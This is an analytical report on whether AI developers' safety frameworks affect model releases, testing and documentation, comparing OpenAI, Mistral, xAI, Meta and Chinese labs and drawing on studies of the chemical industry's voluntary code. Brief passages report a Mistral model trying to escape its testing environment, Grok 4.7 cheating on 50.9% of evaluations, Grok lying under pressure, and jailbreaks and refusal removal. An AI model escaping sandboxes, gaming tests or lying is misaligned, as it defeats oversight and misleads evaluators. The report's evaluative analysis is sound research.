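| OpenAI, gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Capability tests before and after malicious fine-tuning | Delay of about three weeks |
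| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | Automated attacks on the model's refusals | None known |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 updates | Late July 2025 | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | August 2025 | None known | None known |

Moonshot did more than the other two Chinese companies. Its technical report gives the results of automated red-teaming, with categories that include cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. But this tested which requests Kimi K2 would agree to. An open-weight model's capabilities matter more, because users can remove its refusals, and OpenAI's method was designed to measure what a model could do without them. That September, DeepSeek published a safety assessment of an earlier model, R1, in *Nature*, eight months after releasing it. It also mainly concerned harmful answers. The companies may have run other tests privately, but the comparisons in OpenAI's paper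 are among the most detailed public evidence of how dangerous their models were that summer.

The tests delayed gpt-oss, but there is no public sign that they changed it. Altman announced the second delay before the tests were finished, so OpenAI was waiting for results, not responding to a bad one. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI may have released the model because it passed, or it may have already decided to release it and used the tests as a justification. The second explanation gets some support from one of the standards, which was that rivals' models were nearly as dangerous. But the delay is evidence that the tests were more than a justification, because OpenAI gave up a planned date, in a month when Chinese companies were releasing strong open models, to run an experiment that could have embarrassed it.

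Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its model to compete. If so, some of those three weeks had nothing to do with safety. Still, OpenAI did the extra tests and published their results, which its Chinese rivals did not do for their models. This difference is better evidence that frameworks have an effect than the contrast between closed and open models, because the access was the same, but it still comes from comparing one American company with three Chinese ones.

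### Mistral Large 4

Mistral showed that a company can release a model in stages without a safety framework. On 6 October 2026, it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, through its own interface. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow later that month, once security tests were complete, and Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* gave the date as 27 October. Before then, cybersecurity experts and government authorities would test a version with fewer safety restrictions.

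Mistral released the weights on 29 October, 23 days after the preview and two days after the reported date. Stanciuc (2026) confirmed in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that they were on Hugging Face.

Testing a less restricted version is sensible for an open-weight release, because it resembles what a malicious user would have after removing the refusals. It is a weaker test than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning if the testers don't also train the model to be better at attacks. But the idea is the same, and the company released its previous flagship without published results on dangerous capabilities.

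The tests probably could not have stopped the release. Before they were complete, Mistral had promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and it did. A two-day delay is too small to interpret. Mistral also continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after the preview, guided by customer feedback, so if outsiders tested an early version, they tested a slightly different model from the one the public received.

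Mistral reported that the model refused 97% of malicious cyber requests at release, up from 95% in the preview. According to news.at, the company also admitted that the model could make real attacks easier, and said that it had adjusted its protections in response. These are Mistral's own figures and claims, and more training could have improved the refusal rate regardless of what the tests found.

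Mistral gave Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, early access to a version of Large 4 that it did not release publicly and had optimised for advanced cybersecurity work. Orange Cyberdefense promised to control access, keep records of use and leave critical actions to human experts. So Mistral has vetted partners too, but it gives them a specialised model in addition to the one everyone can download, while Anthropic and OpenAI give theirs functions that the public can't have.

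Mistral defends its wider access by arguing that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that the filters on closed models can block that work. It said Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while Opus 5.5 and Astra scored near zero because they refused. Attackers jailbreak the closed models anyway. This is a reasonable complaint about refusals, and the CyberGym scores support it. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because Mistral could have let defenders do the same work through its own service, where it could still have cut off an attacker.

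Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that the company's model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected and prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI have seen similar behaviour in their own models and restricted their most cyber-capable systems, but Mistral published its model's weights within weeks. Mistral's model was less capable overall, so a cautious company might have published the weights too.

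European law could be another reason for the staging. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and freely licensed models lose their exemptions if they pose a systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training uses more than a very high amount of computing power. According to news.at, Mistral does not state in its documents whether Large 4 poses a systemic risk under the law. If it does, Mistral was legally required to assess the model's risks, and may have run the security tests more because of the law than out of its own caution.

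## Could size, market position or culture explain the differences?

Size, market position and culture could explain much of the gap between developers with and without safety frameworks, and country could explain all of it. In June 2026 the five companies with a framework in the *AI Safety Index* were all American or American-owned, and the four without one were Chinese or French. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of a framework from the effects of, for example, wealth, nationality and market position. Economists who studied a similar voluntary code in the chemical industry reached conflicting results even with data on thousands of plants.

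Size, market position and culture are all possible confounders, meaning that each may affect both whether a company adopts a framework and how it releases its models. If rich companies tested more but were no more likely to adopt a framework, wealth would not distort the comparison.

### Size

Much of the cost of testing a model for severe risks does not depend on the developer's size. Any company testing whether its model could help make a biological weapon has to find virologists, write or license test questions, and pay for computing time. A hypothetical $5 million full round of tests would take 5% of yearly revenue at a company earning $100 million, but only 0.05% at one earning $10 billion. A large company also has more lawyers to write a framework and more regulators watching it. Size could therefore lead to both a framework and better testing, even if the framework itself had no effect.

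DeepSeek trains its models on far less computing power than its American rivals. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that training took 4.2 trillion trillion arithmetic operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, about 16 times as many for GPT-5, and 500 trillion trillion for xAI's Grok 4, more than seven times the GPT-5 figure. Epoch AI marks both American estimates as speculative, but only a very large error would put xAI on DeepSeek's scale. Yet xAI launched Grok 4 with only a draft framework and did not publish a report on its tests until 42 days later.

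xAI was not short of money later either. The American Bazaar reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $20 billion (linked in Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest companies, could also afford to write a framework.

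Some tests are also very cheap to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the cost of one of its own tests, in which a model tries to attack a simulated company network. AISI thinks the task would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran ten attempts per model, so testing DeepSeek's model would have cost less than $12 at list prices.

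Building the simulated network cost far more than that, because experts had to design it. But public cyber benchmarks already exist, and Mistral has used one, so the price of running the tests is a poor explanation for why DeepSeek reported no cyber results for V4. Size probably matters more for expensive work such as human uplift trials, which even the leading companies did not report for their flagship models.

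### Market position

Companies that sell mainly to businesses may test their models because customers ask for proof. A bank that wants to build on a model might ask for its system card before signing. The developer would then run the tests to win the sale, even without a framework. That would fit the large gap between the groups on agent attacks, which worry companies that let agents read their email.

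Challengers have different incentives because they can win users by launching sooner, charging less or publishing the weights, and careful testing helps with none of these. AISI compared the prices of pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A developer that competes on price has little reason to add filters and monitoring, which cost money to run.

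The effect of market position on speed is less clear. A leading company can wait without losing its lead if its rivals are far enough behind. OpenAI waited about four weeks before launching GPT-6 Astra, and if the best open-weight models were four months behind, it would still have been ahead of them. But its closest rival was Anthropic, which was releasing strong models at almost the same time. A leader with a rival that close may be under more pressure to launch than a company in fourth place. Market position could therefore make developers with frameworks look slower or faster than they otherwise would.

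### Capability

A capability threshold doesn't restrict the release of a model that falls below it. If a developer without a framework releases such a model quickly and with few safeguards, a developer with a framework might have done the same. A comparison is only informative if both groups include models of similar ability, a condition statisticians call overlap.

In spring 2026, there was little overlap in capability between models from developers with a framework and models from developers without one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models from developers with a framework, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and GPT-5.5 158.2. Among models from developers without one, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for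 any model above 155, which none does. The rule would have applied to all four American models and neither Chinese one, so we could not use the Chinese launches to infer what an American company would have done without the rule. The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so the true order of any two models might be different, but the American models clearly scored higher on average.

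Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's estimate from July covers only cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It is less confident in the result from the longer attacks because it has fewer of them.

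The lag might be longer than these figures suggest. According to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that ratio applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would be seven or eight months. But according to the post, testers who reach open models through third-party services may get degraded copies, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

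AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps in cyber skill it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The next major open model, Kimi K3, set a record among open-weight models but was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. No developer without a framework seems to have had a model near the "critical" level that OpenAI assigned to GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison group has no counterpart to the most informative case of a framework narrowing access.

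Qwen 3.6 Max and GLM-5.1 had probably reached a lower threshold, at which some frameworks would have required protection. A lack of capability is therefore a weak excuse for their answering nearly every hazardous virology question. Both scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, the same as GPT-5 when it came out eight months earlier, in August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already strengthened the biology safeguards on their new models in 2025. A general score is, however, only a rough guide to skill in biology.

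A study could match models by ability instead of launch date, and compare GPT-5 with GLM-5.1. This would restore the overlap, but it would also mean comparing models released at different times. A model that reaches a dangerous level eight months after the first adds less risk, because people can already get similar help elsewhere. A careful company might reasonably protect the first model more strictly, with or without a framework.

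### Country

Country is the hardest confounder to remove because it divides the nine companies almost exactly as frameworks do. If every American company has a framework and no other company does, comparing the two groups can't separate the average effect of having a framework from that of being American. The only exception is xAI before August 2025, an American company that had at most a draft framework.

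The Future of Life Institute explained China's compulsory rules to its reviewers so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the standards of countries where companies publish voluntary policies. The reviewers still concluded that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

American companies increasingly face legal rules too. The institute also gave its reviewers summaries of laws in California, New York and Illinois that were in force or soon would be. The California law had already shaped xAI's December 2025 framework. As more states regulate AI, differences between American and Chinese launches will reflect the two countries' laws more and companies' voluntary policies less.

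Differences in safeguards between Chinese developers can't come from national law or from frameworks, so something else must explain them. On HELM Safety, Alibaba's model scored 0.18 higher than DeepSeek's, while the average developer with a framework scored only 0.10 higher than the average developer without one. The cause of the differences within China might be money, the type of customer, open weights or the priorities of the people in charge.

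### Accounts of xAI's culture

Because xAI is the only American company that recently lacked a finished framework, the comparison depends heavily on whether it was otherwise like its rivals, and former employees say it was not. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports on The Verge's interviews with them. One said that many colleagues had become disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and claimed that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Former staff also complained that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

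Half of xAI's founders had left by then. Musk replied on X that some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" and that the company had unfortunately had to part with some people. His explanation does not contradict the complaints about safety, since a company that reorganises for speed might well be less willing to spend time on testing.

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok's training, has made the most detailed accusations. Mullick reports that Kim sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. Kim mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. He alleges that Ba put rapid development ahead of safety and retaliated against employees who wanted stronger safeguards. xAI and SpaceX had not responded publicly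 when Mullick's article came out.

In October, Kim told the New York City Council he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He also said his boss had called safety work useless. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), a SpaceX representative at the hearing said she did not know about Kim's dismissal. The council's speaker said afterwards that she believed the representative was lying.

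Kim is seeking damages, and the people who spoke to The Verge were anonymous, so these accounts need some caution. But they agree with each other and with the public record of a missed deadline, a late system card and a broken limit on lying. "Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration, because Grok 4.3 declined to answer many hazardous virology questions.

xAI published its finished framework in August 2025, only weeks before Kim's dismissal. If his account is right, managers could have a published policy and still push out someone who wanted to act on the same concerns. xAI's behaviour before August would also be a poor guide to how Anthropic or Google would behave without a framework, since neither is known to have had managers so hostile to safety work.

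Companies with stronger frameworks have also had disputes. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their whistleblowing policies. The reviewers criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. The institute admits that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

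Adjusting for culture by comparing only companies with similar attitudes could remove part of the effect of frameworks, because a framework can itself change a company's culture. It may lead managers to hire testers, name a responsible executive and discuss danger before each launch. If those practices then slow a release, the framework caused the delay, but adjusting for culture would leave that delay out of the estimated effect.

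### Grok's sexualised images

Researchers can detect a confounder without measuring it by comparing the two groups on a negative control outcome, which is one that frameworks do not address. If the groups differ on it, frameworks cannot be the reason, so some other difference between the companies must explain the gap. That difference may also affect the outcomes that frameworks do address.

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, users made sexualised images of real people using Grok. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited reports that some of the images showed children, and that people had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. The scandal contributed to xAI's failing grade for current harms. Most frameworks do not cover this danger, and neither of the two numerical limits in xAI's framework concerned it.

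xAI already had a framework that winter, so the scandal doesn't let us compare a company that had one with a company that didn't. It is more useful as evidence about xAI in mid-2025, when the company had no finished framework. If xAI was unusually careless about a harm that frameworks ignore, the same carelessness could explain why it launched Grok 4 without a system card. The missing framework might then have been another result of that carelessness, not the reason the system card was missing. The former employees' claim that Musk wanted fewer restrictions would connect the scandal, the missing system card and the missing framework.

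This use of a negative control depends on two assumptions. The first is that frameworks have no effect on the control outcome. That may be false, because a company that hires a safety team for biological weapons might ask the same people to check its image generator. The second is that the same confounder affects both outcomes. That is doubtful here, because a company's risk of an image-abuse scandal depends partly on its products, and a developer with no image generator can't have such a scandal, however careless it is.

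Other harms outside the frameworks make xAI look less exceptional. The institute's reviewers noted a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety. They also listed lawsuits over suicides and self-harm that allege failures by OpenAI and Google, in Google's case partly through the chatbot company Character.ai. Meta, OpenAI and Google all had frameworks. If a generally careful culture explained why they test for biological weapons, we might expect it to protect children and vulnerable users too, but it apparently did so only in part.

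### The index's grades

The institute's grades can be used to estimate roughly how much the comparison depends on a few companies. For current harms, which cover safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military work, the reviewers gave the five developers with frameworks a B-, two Cs, a D- and an F. These grades convert to 2.7, 2.0, 2.0, 0.7 and 0, which average 1.48. The four developers without a framework received two grades of C-, a D- and an F, or 1.7, 1.7, 0.7 and 0, which average about 1.03.

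The order reverses if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are left out. Only Meta and xAI remain in the framework group, and their average is 0.35. Here are the same averages for two other domains:

| Domain | All five with frameworks | Meta and xAI only | Four without frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

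The governance and accountability domain is closer to a negative control than the Grok scandal is, because it covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, which frameworks mostly don't address. Yet the gap between companies with and without frameworks is 1.43 in this domain, about 80% of the 1.78 gap in risk assessment, the domain that frameworks address most directly. Companies that write frameworks seem to write other policies too. The test is imperfect because some whistleblowing policies specifically cover breaches of the framework, and because several companies score zero, which hides any differences among them.

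The gap on current harms is also small enough to be chance. There are 126 ways to split these nine grades into a group of five and a group of four, and 31 of them give the group of five a lead at least as large as the real one. If frameworks made no difference, we would still see a gap this large about one time in four. The reversal could also be chance, since two companies picked at random from the last six would have an average as low as Meta and xAI's one time in three.

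The gap also depends on which developers are excluded. Removing Mistral alone raises the average grade of developers without frameworks to 1.37, and the gap almost disappears. Removing xAI alone raises the average of those with frameworks to 1.85, and the gap nearly doubles. Neither exclusion is obviously wrong, so an analyst who chooses exclusions after seeing the grades can get almost any answer. One could also exclude the three leaders because their models are the most capable, but Meta's flagship scored within a few points of theirs on Epoch AI's index, and Meta is far richer than Anthropic.

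The grades are also judgements, and the experts knew which company they were grading. A reviewer who admired a company's framework might unconsciously have graded that company higher in other domains. The institute publishes only average grades, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers disagreed. The grades are good enough to show that Anthropic does more than Mistral on almost everything, but they can't support a specific estimate of how much frameworks reduce harm, or a claim that frameworks have no effect.

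### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Economists have been better able to answer this kind of question about Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short. AI developers also write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them.

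King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, which companies had to report to the government, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

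King and Lenox first studied which companies joined. Larger companies joined more often, as did those that concentrated on chemicals and those with well-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which companies they recognised. Dirtier companies also joined more often. They had more to gain from the code's advice, and perhaps from pointing to their membership after an accident.

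Developers with the most dangerous models have the most to fear from regulators and lawsuits, so they may adopt safety frameworks for protection. The adopters are therefore not necessarily the companies most concerned about safety. King and Lenox also argue that a dominant company such as DuPont may join an industry self-regulation program even if smaller rivals contribute nothing, because it suffers most when the industry's reputation falls. OpenAI or Anthropic might adopt frameworks for the same reason.

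King and Lenox next compared how fast the two groups cleaned up. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between companies. But that estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the code had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

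Other economists studied the programme again with more data and different methods. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) looked at pollution again, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents. In 2005 the programme began to require members to get certified by an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether this reduced emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether it reduced accidents.

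| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Regression, then fixed effects | Members improved more slowly, but not significantly so with fixed effects |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | Members' plants polluted 15.9% more than equivalent plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables, then matching | 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 fewer with matching |
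| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Change of rules in 2005, with instrumental variables | No detectable effect of certification on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Difference-in-differences around 2005 | No significant effect of certification on accidents |

An instrumental variable changes a company's chance of joining but affects the outcome in no other way. To study accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed companies towards the code. They argued that this pressure had no separate effect on whether a plant had an accident. If so, differences in joining that come from the pressure are almost like random assignment. Matching, a simpler method, compares each member with non-members that look similar in the data, so it can't correct for unrecorded factors such as culture.

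The estimates depended heavily on the method, with membership appearing to prevent more than four times as many accidents under instrumental variables as under matching. Results also differed by outcome, as members' plants seemed to pollute more but have fewer accidents over the same years. AI frameworks might likewise narrow access without lengthening the wait before release, so a finding about one outcome can't be assumed to hold for another.

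The certification results suggest that outside audits might not fix weak frameworks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes usually rely on impartial checks, often by third parties, and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The evidence from 2005 suggests that checks may not be enough without the threat of regulation. An early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), found that members' emissions fell no faster after certification began and were higher than non-members' throughout. This does not prove that certification had no effect.

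A code can also help companies without changing what they do. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry. This harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry formed a self-regulatory body. If AI frameworks reassure investors and governments in the same way, companies would have a reason to publish them even if test results never affected a release.

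None of these methods would work on the current AI data. An instrumental variable needs many companies that respond to it, and matching needs a developer that has no framework but otherwise resembles OpenAI. The chemical studies also depended on a law that made plants report their emissions every year, whether or not they had joined the code. No comparable public record covers AI developers' training dates and test results. King and Lenox acknowledged that even the chemical data may have been biased, because members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more accurately. For the same reason, a developer that publishes full test results could look more dangerous than one that publishes none.

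## What happens when one developer changes its policy?

Developers' releases often look different after a change of policy, but something else also changed in each of the three best-documented cases. After xAI adopted a framework in August 2025, it began publishing test results with its new models, though it did not noticeably expand its testing or restrict access. Meta reported far more about Muse Spark than about Llama 4, but it already had a framework when it released Llama 4. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, and six weeks later it withheld its most capable model from the public.

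### The method

Comparing a company with its own past removes whatever stays the same about it. xAI was an American company run by Elon Musk both before and after August 2025, so neither fact can explain a change in its releases. Let $Y_{it}$ be an outcome for company $i$ in period $t$, such as the number of days it waits before a release:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\tau D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

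Here $\alpha_i$ represents the company's lasting traits, such as its country, and $\lambda_t$ represents anything that affects all companies in a period, such as fiercer competition. $D_{it}$ is 1 if the new policy is in force and 0 otherwise, $\tau$ is the policy's effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random variation.

Subtracting the company's "before" from its "after" cancels $\alpha_i$ and leaves $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)+\tau$, plus chance. That still mixes the policy with everything else that happened in the meantime. A second company whose policy stayed the same gives an estimate of $\lambda_2-\lambda_1$ alone, so subtracting its change isolates $\tau$. This is difference-in-differences, with $T$ for the company that changed its policy and $C$ for the comparison company:

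$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{T,2}-\bar Y_{T,1})-(\bar Y_{C,2}-\bar Y_{C,1})$$

The method does not require the two companies to be alike. It assumes that, without the new policy, both would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends:

$$E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid D=1]=E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid D=0]$$

The left side is again a counterfactual.

In this invented example, one company adopts a framework in June and the other never has one.

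| Invented company | Wait before June | Wait after June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a framework | 20 days | 35 days | +15 |
| No framework | 60 days | 70 days | +10 |

The estimated effect is 15 − 10 = 5 days. Comparing the two companies after June would suggest frameworks halve the wait. Looking only at the first company would suggest its framework added 15 days. But if the first company was also growing fast and would have slowed by 15 days anyway, the true effect is zero, not 5 days.

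Researchers usually test the assumption by checking whether the two companies followed similar trends over several earlier periods. This is hard with AI developers because they make few major releases a year and almost never publish when training ended.

### xAI after August 2025

It is not clear that xAI's policy became stricter in August 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks commitment by commitment. Of the 27 commitments in xAI's February draft that changed in substance, xAI weakened or dropped 17 in the finished policy and strengthened 10. For example, it weakened its promise of outside red-teaming of the safeguards. But the draft was not yet in force, so xAI moved from a stronger plan to a weaker policy that it said it was following.

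xAI's documentation improved the most. It took 42 days to publish a report on Grok 4, but it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August with a model card. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the same main frameworks from May 2025 until the following February, so they can serve as comparisons. Both published reports on launch day for their mid-2025 flagships. If they also had no delay afterwards, the estimated effect of the policy change is a 42-day reduction in xAI's reporting delay.

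That figure depends on one slow launch, and xAI was the only one of the three companies with any lag to reduce. If competition had made all three more careless about reporting, or public pressure had made all three more careful, the change might not have shown up at a company that already had no lag.

The timing of the change is another problem, because public criticism may have prompted both the framework and the late Grok 4 card. xAI published them on the same day, weeks after researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the launch. Studies of job-training programmes face a similar problem. People often enrol just after losing a job, so their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without the training. Likewise, a company that writes a policy after an unusually bad launch is likely to do better next time even without the policy.

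Later cards are even weaker evidence, because California began to require them. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the state's law, large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and would also have applied to a company with no framework of its own.

xAI's testing is harder to compare, because it published nothing about Grok 4 at launch and its adviser said it had run dangerous capability evaluations. Adoption may therefore have changed what xAI reported more than what it tested. For Grok 4.1, in November 2025, the company reported tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, of troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments and of genetic cloning, along with two cyber benchmarks. It found results broadly similar to Grok 4's. It reported nothing on AI research,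 and the institute's reviewers still complained of "gaping holes" in mid-2026.

Neither safeguards nor access has clearly improved. xAI measured a 43% rate of lying under pressure for Grok 4, and the Center for AI Safety later measured 48.3% for Grok 4.3, though the two may have run the benchmark differently. In October 2026, Grok 4.7 still performed cyber tasks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models refused. iAfrica reports that Grok 4.7 cheated to get a good score in 50.9% of Gray Swan's tests for that behaviour, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. We can't tell whether xAI had got better or worse without the same test on a Grok model from before August 2025.

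xAI itself was also changing, and half of its founders had left by early 2026. If Devin Kim's allegations in Mullick's report are right, xAI may have lost people who would have applied the framework, which would hide some of the framework's benefit.

### xAI's fall in the safety index

The Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth of eight companies in December 2025 and seventh of nine in July 2026. Both rankings came after xAI had adopted its framework, so they can't be used to compare the company before and after adoption. In December the institute praised xAI for having published the framework. The first ranking used evidence up to 8 November 2025 and the second up to 3 June 2026.

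The table shows what happened to each company's score, out of a maximum of 4.3, and to its framework between those two dates.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Framework between the two dates | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Pause pledge weakened | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Main framework unchanged | Both times |
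| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Revised | Both times |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Revised slightly | First time only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | None | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Rewritten | Second time only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | None | Neither time |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | None | Neither time |

The ranks exaggerate the change, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from last in December, but xAI's score also fell substantially. The three Chinese companies, which had no framework at either date, fell by 0.30 on average, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the fall specific to xAI is 0.22. Using OpenAI as the comparison instead raises the estimate to 0.49. DeepSeek did not change its policy, yet its score fell further than xAI's.

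xAI's policy is an unlikely cause of the fall. Its only revision between the two dates, in December 2025, made nine changes of substance by Zhu's count, and eight of them strengthened or added a commitment. In the index's two domains closest to frameworks, risk assessment and safety frameworks, xAI's grade dropped by one step each, from D to D- and from D+ to D. The larger drops were from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing.

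One reason for the last of these may be that xAI did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, for the first time since the first edition. The institute counts survey participation as part of information sharing. Meta began answering the survey that year, and its largest rise was in information sharing. The grades therefore partly reflect how much each company told the institute.

The index also changed. The institute added indicators for serious safety incidents and military use, and two of the eight reviewers left while one joined. The new indicators probably did little to lower xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F.

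### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and launched Llama 4 two months later. It said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber dangers but did not share the results. A year later, it published long reports on tests of Muse Spark that covered biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. Meta had a framework both times, so adopting one cannot explain the difference. The more relevant change is the framework's second version, which Zhu dates to 7 April 2026. Axios reported the launch of Muse Spark the next day.

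Meta's biology and chemistry tests covered scientific knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, finding mistakes in laboratory work, and carrying out scientific tasks as an agent. Its researchers tested both the normal model and a version trained to be helpful without refusing. They ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, so they regarded the results as a lower limit on what the model could do. The model still did well enough to earn its "high" rating, which Meta reduced to "moderate or lower" after mitigation.

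The first framework ruled out releasing a model rated "high" and called for work to reduce the risk to moderate. The second called for releasing such a model with mitigations if Meta had strong evidence that they would withstand attacks. Meta listed this change in its change log. Zhu classes it as a weakening with some strengthening. Muse Spark might also have passed the old rule once Meta had reduced the risk.

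Meta had probably seen Muse Spark's test results before it published the new rule. The results may have led Meta to add safeguards, which would be gating, or Meta may have adjusted its rule to suit a model it had already decided to release. The two documents came only a day apart, so outsiders had no time to observe how Meta applied the rule to a model other than the one it was written alongside.

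Similarly, in late March 2025, about a week before launching Llama 4, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. Zhu found that the new file no longer covered models that merely matched the best existing ones. If Meta thought Llama 4 only matched its rivals, the framework might not have applied to it. That would help explain why Meta shared so little, although there is no public evidence that it made this judgement.

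Meta's policy change has a large estimated effect on documentation when Meta is compared with companies whose status stayed the same. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud reported no dangerous capability results for their flagships in mid-2026, while Meta went from sharing none to sharing results in three areas. On the index, Meta's score rose by 0.52 relative to the three Chinese companies but by only 0.25 relative to OpenAI.

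Neither comparison separates the effect of Meta's new framework from the effect of its new management. Meta had reorganised its AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers linked Meta's greater interest in advanced AI risks to the change of leaders. California's reporting law also took effect between the two launches. It applied to OpenAI as well, but OpenAI was already publishing test results, so subtracting OpenAI's change would not remove the law's effect on Meta.

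Meta may also have changed how it gives access to its models. It published Llama 4's weights, but its "moderate or lower" rating for Muse Spark would make little sense if users could download the model and remove its safeguards. Keeping control of the model may therefore have reduced the danger more than the revised framework did.

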